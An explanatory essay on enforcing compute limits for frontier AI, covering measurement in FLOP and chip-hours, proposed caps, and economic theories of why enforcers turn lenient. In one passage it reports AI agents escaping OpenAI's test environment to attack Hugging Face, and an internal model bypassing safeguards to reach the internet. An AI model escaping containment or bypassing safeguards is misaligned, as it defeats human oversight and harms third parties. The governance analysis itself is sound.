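# Who can enforce limits on frontier AI compute without going easy on violators?

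## What is a compute limit, and who would enforce it?

Companies build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, by running very large amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips. This arithmetic is called compute, whether it is used to train a model, improve it or run it for customers. A compute limit is a binding ceiling on compute. It can apply to a single training run, a whole company, or the share of a company's compute that goes to one activity.

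People who want compute limits mostly want more time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability appear. Compute is one of the few inputs to AI development that takes up floor space and uses electricity, so outsiders may be able to count it. But a limit also needs an enforcer to decide whether a company has broken it and whether the company should be penalized. Most of the bodies that could do this have something to lose by being strict.

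### Counting compute

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers store with a decimal point. (FLOP/s, which looks almost the same on the page, gives a chip's speed and not the work it has done.) For language models, engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

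Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling the number of tokens doubles the compute to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Chip-hours are the other common measure. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If it runs at 40 per cent of that in practice, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips, and 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as many chip-hours. These figures are rounded, and real runs vary a good deal in efficiency.

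### Four rules that are easy to confuse

A *reporting threshold* is an amount of compute above which duties begin. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model against attack, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework. Neither law caps compute, so a company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP without breaking either, provided it met the duties that apply above each threshold.

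A *ceiling on a training run* would forbid any run above it. This is the simplest limit on this list to state, but it can go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules tied to a model's characteristics, including training compute, may become outdated quickly because a system's abilities now also depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. They would instead regulate large developers as companies. Their objection applies to model-based regulation in general, but it seems stronger against a ceiling than against a reporting threshold. An outdated threshold leads to unnecessary or missing reports, while an outdated ceiling stops harmless projects or lets dangerous ones through.

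A *cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities research* restricts what a company does with its chips overall, but not the size of any one run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15 per cent, with regular disclosures that an outside auditor would check. In their worked example, reallocation cuts a company's capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year, which they say is probably not enough. Because the cap is a share, a developer that doubles its stock of chips may double the compute it spends on research and still comply.

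A *licence* is permission in advance, either to obtain chips or to start a run. Chip licences already exist. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese firms. As ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any such centre that gives Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of that size would need over a year to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP, so the American threshold is fairly low. But the rule is meant to hold back Chinese laboratories, and a US company training at home needs no licence under it.

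Licences to start a training run are still only proposals. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework under which a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply to developers that train with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. By November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing regulators that could block training as well as release, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*.

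The laws at the centre of the debate contain no binding cap on training compute. Business Standard looked at the EU Act, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act and found no limit on how quickly models can improve themselves. It is hard to rule out an obscure cap in some other country's law, but the companies and researchers who called for limits in autumn 2026 wrote about them as something still to be created. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill in the US Congress that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Congress has not passed the bill, and it would ban the AI itself, with compute serving at most as evidence that someone was close to building it.

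### Five jobs, six candidates

Enforcing a compute limit involves at least five jobs: writing the rule, measuring what companies do, judging whether they have broken it, imposing the penalty, and granting exceptions. Different bodies can do these jobs. Granting exceptions is easy to overlook, but an enforcer that punishes every breach is still lenient in effect if it exempts anyone who asks.

The American chip rule shows how several of these jobs can fall to one agency. By ChinaTalk's account, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Much of the measuring starts with the data centres, which must answer questions about who their customers are. Commerce does nearly everything else. It does the judging, can impose export restrictions on providers that fail to get a licence within ninety days, and decides each application case by case, with no stated factors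 to guide it. ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts whether Commerce will enforce it.

Six kinds of body could take on some of these jobs for frontier compute:

- A legislature writes the rule, and can also vote to waive it.
- A court judges breaches and orders penalties once somebody brings a case.
- The public (customers, journalists, employees, voters) can punish a company with its custom or its anger, though only for what it finds out.
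- An agency can do all five jobs if the statute allows, and usually knows the industry best.
- An auditor measures and reports, often for a fee from the company under inspection. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's, belong here too.
- An international body could watch states as well as companies. OpenAI's leaders proposed international oversight with independent inspections as early as 2023.

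### Leniency and independence

An enforcer is lenient when it chooses to overlook or excuse a breach that it knows of or could easily find, or to delay or reduce the penalty. Failing to catch a well-hidden breach is not leniency. An enforcer is independent when its appointment, pay, budget and tenure are protected from the people who gain from its leniency.

Suppose a school's drama department has £10,000 for the year and must stop spending when the money runs out. By March it has spent £11,500, and the spring play is three weeks away. The bursar should freeze the account, but she reports to the head teacher, who has already invited the mayor, so she charges the extra £1,500 to next year's budget. This is leniency, though everybody involved would probably call it common sense. If the school's governors appointed her and set her pay, she would be independent of the head and more likely to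 freeze the account, because the head could do nothing to her. But she might still let the play go ahead because the children have learned their lines, since independence doesn't remove her other reasons for leniency.

### Why not leave it to the companies?

When a company limits itself, it holds all five jobs, so it can change the limit without an outsider's agreement. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a rulebook it writes for itself, and dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

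Companies have nevertheless stopped work to their own disadvantage. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed other development and halted work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Axios reports that the pause in reinforcement learning, in August, lasted two weeks. In September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, Business Standard reports. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors as a result.

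Both of those pauses followed an accident, but Anthropic says its own did not. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop a more capable one. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation, and quotes him as saying that Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Anthropic therefore set the standard and will also decide whether it has met it. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure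 of Intelligence*, also warns investors that the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation that would include speed limits, but he rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", but complains that the audits Amodei wants have no obvious means of enforcement. Over 1,000 employees of frontier companies also signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

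American antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to police one another by agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. It also warns that existing exemptions only partly protect such deals. A company that wants its rivals bound by the same limit therefore has a practical reason to want the government involved.

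### Pachocki's common limits

The best-known proposal for a shared limit came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 22 November 2026, he called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would commit to staying within a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next one.

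Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a passage it did not see in training. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.76 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.1 equally likely options. Pachocki reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. He writes that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at around 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be.

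A limit of this kind caps what a run produces. Its one advantage over a compute limit is that better methods would show up in the score, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. Pachocki himself lists weaknesses. Companies test on different data, the score matches no task anyone cares about, nobody knows how low it can go, and it doesn't measure what happens after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models much more capable.

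Scores are hard to compare between companies even when the test text is the same. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their scores, measured as loss per token, are 1.0 and 0.77, and a naive rule would stop only one of them. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and it probably is. Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and method of splitting text to publish a score of 0.819 for its own base model, and has suggested measuring loss per byte of text in future. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more worried about deliberate gaming. He says that a developer could surely worsen its score while hardly hurting the abilities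 it wants, and he prefers caps on compute.

None of this settles who would enforce a limit. Pachocki gives no value for the first limit, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gives no starting date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The proposal also names no penalty and no one to impose one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea the same day. For now, it depends on rivals agreeing to it and keeping their word.

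## Why would an enforcer let a violation pass?

Naming an enforcer for a compute limit doesn't ensure that violators will be punished. By the time the enforcer learns of a breach, the model may already be trained, and no penalty can undo that. Punishing the company might discourage the next breach, but that benefit is uncertain and may take years to arrive. The harms of punishing (a lawsuit, angry customers, lost jobs) come at once, and some of them fall on the enforcer.

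Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in lenders, tax inspectors, auditors and central banks. They have found several reasons for leniency, and a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, a well-paid regulator may refuse every bribe and still sincerely believe that a fine would do more harm than good.

### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

An enforcer faces *time inconsistency* when it wants people to believe a threat beforehand but would rather not carry it out afterwards. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described an example in socialist economies, where the state covered firms' losses, so managers could largely ignore profit. He called this a *soft budget constraint*, meaning that a firm has a fixed budget on paper but can expect more money when it runs out.

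Most explanations of soft budgets were political, for example that governments wanted to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender who cares only about profit can also end up bailing out borrowers.

In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank for one unit of capital. A good project finishes in one period and repays the bank with a profit. A poor project needs a second period and a second unit, and the bank can't tell which kind a project is until it has lent the first unit. Suppose a poor project returns 1.3 units on average once it is complete. If the bank had known the project was poor, it would have refused to lend, because the project costs 2 units. But once the first unit is spent, lending a second brings back 1.3 on average. The bank loses 0.7 by continuing and 1 by stopping, so it continues.

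Entrepreneurs can anticipate this too. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that an entrepreneur with a poor project gains from completing it, through perks or reputation, but loses if the bank stops it. She would not apply if she believed the bank would stop the project. But the bank cannot make that threat believable, because both sides would want to renegotiate later, so it ends up funding poor projects along with good ones.

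Splitting the money between two banks can make the threat to stop funding credible. If the original bank has nothing left to lend, the entrepreneur needs a new lender, who cannot see how carefully the original bank supervised the project. The original bank must also share the final return, so it has less reason to supervise well, and the project becomes less valuable. If the expected return on one more unit of funding drops from 1.3 to 0.9, nobody will provide that unit, and entrepreneurs with poor projects will stay away.

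Splitting the money between two banks makes the threat to stop funding a poor project credible only for projects in the middle of the range. If finishing the project returns more than 1 even with two banks, somebody will always rescue it. If it returns less than 1 with a single bank, the threat is already credible without a split. Small banks also tend to turn away good projects that are slow to pay off.

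Under a compute limit, the sunk investment is the trained model. Once a company has spent a billion dollars on a forbidden run, the enforcer has to choose between keeping a useful model and deleting it. Dewatripont and Maskin remark in a footnote that even the threat of jail may not be very credible if the project can't be finished without the entrepreneur. A government that relied on a developer for its own software would face much the same problem.

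A bigger breach can even earn more leniency than a small one. *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints* (2025) includes a case in which a province decides how much of a town's deficit to cover after seeing its size. The province weighs the cost of paying against the harm from leaving the gap open, and chooses

rescue = (χ × deficit − α) / (χ + κ)

where χ measures how steeply the harm rises with the uncovered deficit, and α and κ measure how much it costs the province to pay. The rescue cannot fall below zero or exceed a fixed cap. With χ and κ at 1 and α at 2, a deficit of 2 brings no rescue, a deficit of 6 brings 2, and a deficit of 10 brings 4. Towns that expect this have less reason to keep their deficits small. The result depends on the assumption that harm grows faster than the deficit does. It would carry over to AI if punishing a very large breach threatened to bring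 down a company that many others depended on, but not if the enforcer could fine the company and leave it running.

### Capture and collusion

The bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model is honest and protects its own money. But enforcers usually protect other people's interests, and a company can try to change their minds. Stigler observed in *The theory of economic regulation* that the state's power to prohibit, compel, give or take money makes it a potential resource or threat to every industry. He argued that fairly small groups can often turn this power to their advantage. Regulatory capture occurs when an enforcer's decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees.

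Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, treat capture as a problem of hidden information. Congress asks an agency to find out a firm's true costs, and sometimes the agency obtains proof that the firm could produce more cheaply. The firm would lose profit if the agency reported this, so it can afford to share some of that profit with officials who conceal the proof, perhaps by giving them well-paid jobs later.

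Congress could outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for its reports, but this gets expensive. Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should also reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from the agency's decision. In their model, this means giving the firm weaker incentives to cut its costs, which leaves it less profit to protect. They also find that an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, measuring inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. By this account, a developer would be in a strong position if it alone held the records of its chip use.

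The argument assumes that the agency can hide evidence, and that the two sides trust each other enough to keep a secret bargain that no court would enforce. But capture may not need a bargain. In *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010), the firm supplies information that the regulator would otherwise have to produce itself, and the regulator passes it on. The regulator saves itself work without taking a bribe, and the political body above it sees the firm's version of the facts.

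Hiring an outsider is a natural response. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager they check, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. They found that the best contract for shareholders may include random external audits. The paper assumes, rather than shows, that external auditors are honest, which matters a great deal when the audited company chooses and pays them. They also found that a harsher punishment for the manager makes collusion more expensive to prevent, because he is willing to pay a larger bribe to avoid it.

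Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, consider the case where every available inspector might take a bribe. Their solution is to send two at once and make each a risk to the other. Suppose a company would gain 10 from a false report. It needs both inspectors to lie, so it can offer each at most 5. If their reports disagree, the principal (whoever sent them) gives the honest inspector a reward of 6 and the liar a punishment worth 6.

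Each inspector does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. If the other tells the truth, an inspector who lies gets a bribe of 5 and a punishment of 6, for a net loss of 1, while an honest one gets nothing. If the other lies, lying brings 5 and honesty brings 6. Yet both inspectors would be better off if they both lied than if they both told the truth.

The scheme fails if the inspectors can talk to each other, and repeated dealings make collusion more likely. Kofman and Lawarree think it reasonable to rule out communication when the principal has a very large pool of inspectors. The scheme would be a poor fit for a small profession whose members met on every job. The principal must also pay for two inspections. To save money, the principal could send the second inspector only some of the time, but this stops collusion only if that inspector sometimes knows that a colleague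 has already inspected the company and the company cannot tell whether he knows.

Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, found that more frequent audits help when people can forge evidence, but make no difference if the auditor is honest or if a dishonest auditor can only conceal evidence. A compute limit that relied on company logs would therefore need different auditing depending on whether anyone could fake the logs or only withhold them.

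### Paying enforcers to be honest

A bribe is less tempting to somebody with a good job to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing them if they took money. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, writes the condition for taking a bribe as

w − v < b × (1 − p) / p

Whether an official takes a bribe depends on its size, her chance of being caught, and how much more her job pays than she could earn elsewhere. If the bribe is $300,000 and her chance of being caught is one half, her job must pay at least $300,000 more than the alternative to keep her honest. If the chance falls to one quarter, it must pay at least $900,000 more.

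Such salaries would cost taxpayers a lot and attract many applicants. Becker and Stigler proposed a bond. The official pays a large sum on joining, earns roughly the interest on it as extra pay, and gets the sum back as a pension if she retires with a clean record. If she takes a bribe, she forfeits it. The government thus recovers most of the cost of the salary premium in advance.

A bond works only if the official can raise the money and trusts the government to return it. Employers rarely ask for anything like it. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Katz, Lang, Summers and a colleague asked why firms spend so much on watching their staff when, according to simple theory, they should monitor little and impose huge penalties. They thought the most plausible reasons were legal restrictions on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishment does to morale.

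The condition above also treats the chance of detection, p, as fixed, but Olken points out that it may depend on how many colleagues are honest. If corrupt officials never report one another and make up a fifth of the staff, p is 0.8 and a premium of $75,000 is enough to resist the same bribe. If they make up four fifths, the premium has to be $1.2 million. An agency can therefore stay honest or stay corrupt on the same pay, and a temporary crackdown can have permanent effects if it moves the agency from corrupt to honest.

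Another option is to pay enforcers out of the fines they collect. Becker and Stigler favoured giving private enforcers a large role, but *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner's reply, argues that private enforcement is clearly better in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed. One difficulty, developed in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, is that an enforcer paid by the number of detections may hold back, because strong deterrence would leave it fewer violations to detect and so reduce its revenue. Rewards can also tempt an enforcer to invent offences. Kofman and Lawarree avoid that problem by assuming that an inspector cannot falsify a report without the company's help.

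All of these schemes deal with an enforcer's private temptations, but none deals with an enforcer who believes that enforcing the rule would be bad for the country.

### Appointing someone stricter than society

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed a remedy for the honest but soft-hearted enforcer. He was writing about central banks. Economists had argued for decades about whether central banks should follow fixed rules or use discretion, and *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) traces that literature back to Henry Simons's 1936 article on "rules versus authorities."

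A central bank wants people to expect low inflation. But once workers have agreed their wages for the year, a little surprise inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment. Workers know this and ask for higher wages in advance. The country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs, even though the central bank meant well throughout.

Rogoff's solution was to appoint a central bank governor who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Suppose society's loss is the square of the employment shortfall plus χ times the square of excess inflation. The governor puts a larger weight on inflation, χ + ε. Rogoff showed that the best ε is above zero, because workers then expect less inflation. He also showed that it is finite, because a governor who cared only about inflation would not respond to an oil shock, and unemployment would soar.

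This assumes that everybody knows the governor's preferences and that the government can't overrule or replace her. If it can, people will pay attention to the government's preferences instead. For compute, the equivalent would be an enforcement chief who minds breaches more than the average voter does and whom the president can't dismiss for fining a popular company. She should still be able to recognise an emergency.

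### Setting a limit when penalties are weak

An enforcer may have only modest penalties at its disposal, however strict it is. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, asked what the best limit on government borrowing looks like in that case. They compare how society and the government value the same choice:

society: θU(ω + b) + δ(V(b) − P)

government: θU(ω + b) + βδ(V(b) − P)

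The government has revenue ω and borrows b. U is the value of spending the total today, and V is the value of the future, which depends on the debt. δ is an ordinary discount for time, and P is the penalty, which hurts both society and the government. The need for spending, θ, varies with events such as recessions, and only the government observes it. The two lines differ in β, which lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.7, the government gives the future only 70 per cent of the weight that society does, so it borrows too much and takes the penalty less seriously than society does.

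Society would like to let the government borrow more when the need is real. But it cannot observe the true need, θ, and a government with ordinary needs will claim to have exceptional ones. Halac and Yared find that it is best to impose no penalty for staying within the limit and the largest available penalty, given the level of debt, for exceeding it. Intermediate penalties use up resources without producing enough discipline. If the distribution of needs meets a further condition, as many common distributions do, the best rule is a simple borrowing limit.

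Under a borrowing limit, a government with low needs borrows as much as it wants, one with higher needs stops at the limit, and one with extreme needs may break the limit and accept the punishment. The best rule allows for such breaches only when the available penalties are weak and extreme needs are fairly unlikely. Otherwise, society does better with a looser limit that every government would obey.

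An enforcer with stronger penalties can set a tighter limit and still see fewer breaches. An AI agency with weak powers should therefore not start with a very low compute ceiling, even if one looks attractive for safety. It would have to punish often, and each punishment would have serious drawbacks.

Two of the assumptions matter for AI. One is that the penalty hurts society as well as the violator. Switching off a data centre does this, but a fine mostly transfers money. Halac and Yared note that if penalties hurt only the violator, and a wide enough range were available, the best rule would use intermediate penalties. A sliding scale of fines may therefore work better for compute limits than a single drastic sanction.

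The other assumption is that society has committed itself to the penalties in advance. The government in the model can borrow as much as it likes, but nobody can waive the penalties, so the model excludes the leniency that could undermine a compute limit. Halac and Yared (2017), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement*, drop this assumption and look for punishments that a government would have its own reasons to carry out. In their later work, the punishment is temporary overspending. A rough counterpart for compute would be rival developers responding to a breach by abandoning their own limits for a while. They would probably do this willingly, but the punishment would add to the behaviour that the limit was meant to prevent.

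### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer would gain G = $2 billion by exceeding a compute limit. An agency detects a breach with probability p = 0.8, and the law sets a fine of F billion dollars. The agency doesn't always impose it, because larger fines provoke more lobbying and more worry about jobs. It fines a company that it has caught with probability

s = 1 − F/12

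so a fine of $3 billion goes ahead three times in four, and a fine of $12 billion never does. The developer breaks the limit unless the expected fine, p × s × F, is more than $2 billion.

If the agency always imposed the fine, any fine above $2.5 billion would deter the developer, and a bigger fine would always deter more. Under political pressure, however, the agency imposes a $6 billion fine only half the time, so the expected fine is 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = $2.4 billion. Raising the fine to $10 billion lowers the chance that the agency imposes it from one half to one sixth, which reduces the expected fine to $1.33 billion and makes the law a weaker deterrent.

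A $6 billion fine is the strongest deterrent available to this agency. Fines between about $3.6 billion and $8.4 billion deter the developer, but smaller fines are too low and the agency imposes larger ones too rarely. Better detection wouldn't make the $10 billion fine a deterrent, because the expected fine would be only $1.67 billion even if the agency caught every breach.

Now suppose a court can impose the same $10 billion fine when the agency fails to, and would act in a quarter of detected cases, whatever the agency does. A detected violation goes unpunished only if both let it pass, which happens with probability 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.625. The expected fine rises to 0.8 × 0.375 × $10 billion = $3 billion, so the developer complies even though the court would let most detected violations pass.

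But the court and the agency may respond to the same pressure. In the worst case, the court acts every time the agency does, and a few times when the agency doesn't. The chance of a fine is then just the court's 0.25, so the expected fine is $2 billion and the developer breaks even. Kofman and Lawarree identified this weakness in their two inspectors, although here the enforcers don't have to communicate, only follow the same news.

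| Arrangement | Chance of a fine after detection | Expected fine | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency alone, $6bn fine | 50% | $2.4bn | Yes |
| Agency alone, $10bn fine | 17% | $1.33bn | No |
| Agency and independent court, $10bn fine | 37.5% | $3.0bn | Yes |
| Agency and court under the same pressure, $10bn fine | 25% | $2.0bn | Breaks even |
| Stricter agency chief, $10bn fine | 58% | $4.67bn | Yes |
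| Automatic penalty, $10bn fine | 100% | $8.0bn | Yes |

Rogoff's remedy is the stricter chief, who gives the political cost half as much weight, so s = 1 − F/24. An automatic penalty follows from a measured breach without a new decision to impose it. It does best, but only because it sets s to 1 by definition. A legislature under the same pressure could still repeal the penalty before it came due.

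The straight line for s is the most doubtful part of the example. If the agency imposed half of all fines regardless of size, a $10 billion fine would have an expected cost of $4 billion, and the usual advice to raise penalties would be right. Nobody has measured this relationship for frontier AI companies. An agency would probably find it harder to impose a fine that could threaten a company's survival than one the company could pay from its cash.

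### The case for some leniency

An enforcer with no discretion will sometimes punish a company that complied. Suppose the measurements in the example wrongly show a breach by 5 per cent of compliant developers. Each compliant developer then faces an expected fine of 0.05 × 10 = $0.5 billion under the automatic penalty, compared with about $0.08 billion under the lenient agency. These errors also weaken the automatic penalty's deterrent effect slightly, because complying now lowers a developer's expected fine by $7.5 billion instead of $8 billion. Letting developers challenge the measurements would help the innocent, but it would also let violators argue for leniency.

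Needs that nobody foresaw when writing the rule are a stronger reason for flexibility. A developer that has used its whole allowance might discover a dangerous flaw in a model already in public use and need another large run to fix it. A rule that forbade this would be foolish. Halac and Yared's result suggests letting the developer do the run and pay the penalty. If the need is as serious as the developer claims, the run will still be worth it. An argument for flexible limits is therefore not necessarily an argument for forgiving fines. Still, a company that pays billions to repair its product in the public interest will feel badly treated, and next time it may leave the flaw unfixed.

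A badly chosen rule can also do worse than case-by-case judgement. *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026) compares several ways of running a central bank in a simulated economy. Leaving decisions to the bank's discretion is worse than binding it to a perfect plan, by the equivalent of 0.07 per cent of consumption. But discretion beats the Taylor rule, a standard formula for setting interest rates, by 0.06 per cent, though one group of households is worse off. A simple rule designed for that economy beats the Taylor rule by 0.11 per cent. These are small differences in a single model of monetary policy, so they are weak evidence about how much discretion is right for AI. They do show that the choice between rules and discretion depends heavily on which rule is used.

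An enforcer may also let a violation pass because the penalty would do more harm than the breach. If a developer exceeds its limit slightly and the only sanction is to cut off its chips, the hospitals and businesses that use its models may suffer more than anyone would have from the extra training. Most people would want the enforcer to hold back. But the developer can expect this leniency, so the threat doesn't deter it. Giving the enforcer milder penalties, such as delaying the developer's next training run or imposing a fine that grows with the size of the breach, is probably better than relying on it to impose the severe one.

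Scaling penalties to the size of the violation also gives violators a reason to limit how far they go, an argument economists usually trace to Stigler (1974), *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If kidnapping is punished as severely as murder, a kidnapper has less reason to spare the victim. Similarly, if a company faces the same penalty for exceeding a limit by 1 per cent or by 500 per cent, the penalty gives it no reason to stop at 1 per cent.

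Strict enforcement also costs money. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To stop collusion, she must reward all of them for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. Tolerating some corruption can cost less, but it weakens deterrence. Weaker deterrence is easier to accept for unpaid taxes, which the state can collect later, than for a training run that might produce something dangerous.

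The timing of an exception may matter more than its generosity. A developer that asks to exceed the limit before it starts training has no finished model to offer and has sunk little money into the run, so the enforcer loses little by refusing. If the developer asks afterwards, the enforcer is in the same position as Dewatripont and Maskin's bank after the first unit of capital has been spent.

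## What can an enforcer of compute limits measure, and where does judgement remain?

If an enforcer finds a breach and waives the penalty, somebody will probably ask why. It can go easy on a company less visibly by deciding a doubtful question in the company's favour, so that no breach goes on the record. A tax inspector, for example, has to explain cancelling a £50,000 bill, but may never have to explain accepting that a ski chalet is business premises.

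An enforcer can hide leniency only where there is room for doubt about whether a limit was broken. People can argue for years about whether an experiment was safety research, but not for long about a meter reading. An honest ruling on a hard case isn't leniency, but outsiders can't easily tell it from a lenient one. So it matters how much of a compute limit an enforcer can check by measurement.

### Turning chip-hours into a percentage

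Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent cap relies on audited reports, which they call verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). They published the procedure quickly in November 2026 and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

The company first logs every workload in a database. Each entry gives the type of chip, the hours of chip time, when the job ran and who ran it. For a research job, it also identifies the code and data, any further jobs or AI agents that the job started, and any AI agent that launched it. For customer work, it gives the model, the tokens, whether the results feed into training, and a transcript unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one. Software can record nearly all of this without human judgement.

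The company then has to add up hours on different chips. Newer chips do more work in an hour, so Larsen and Dean convert all hours into one unit, such as the H100-hour, and want companies to publish their conversion ratios. Suppose a company spends 6 million hours on H100s serving customers and 1 million hours on a newer chip doing capabilities research. By raw hours, research takes 14 per cent of its compute. If an hour on the newer chip counts as two H100-hours, research takes 25 per cent, and if it counts as three, 33 per cent.

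No single ratio is right for every job. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips can deliver very different amounts of computing depending on the network between them and the software they run. An enforcer could use the manufacturers' peak speeds, which would be crude but would leave companies less to negotiate over than ratios measured on their own workloads.

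Classifying the work takes the most judgement. Larsen and Dean would have AI systems and human reviewers separate capabilities research from other work. They count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. Experiments on algorithms and data count, as does training more capable models. They describe other research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, but plenty of work lies between "any" and "minimal". For example, training a model to admit when it doesn't know something reduces false answers but also improves the company's product. Larsen and Dean concede that a precise definition is hard to give, but they think the exact line matters little as long as no permitted work can improve capabilities much.

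A strict line may also discourage useful work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns against accounting rules that penalize responsible risk management. If safety research with commercial by-products has to share a 15 per cent allowance with everything else, managers may well cut it first.

The last estimate is of idle compute, which consists of spare machines kept ready in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks that aren't yet in use. These estimates form a short table, shown here for Larsen and Dean's example company before and after reallocation.

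| Use of compute | No slowdown | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Even the company in the right-hand column would break the 15 per cent cap. Larsen and Dean's summary figures for capabilities are 66 and 20 per cent because they also count the customer work that feeds back into training.

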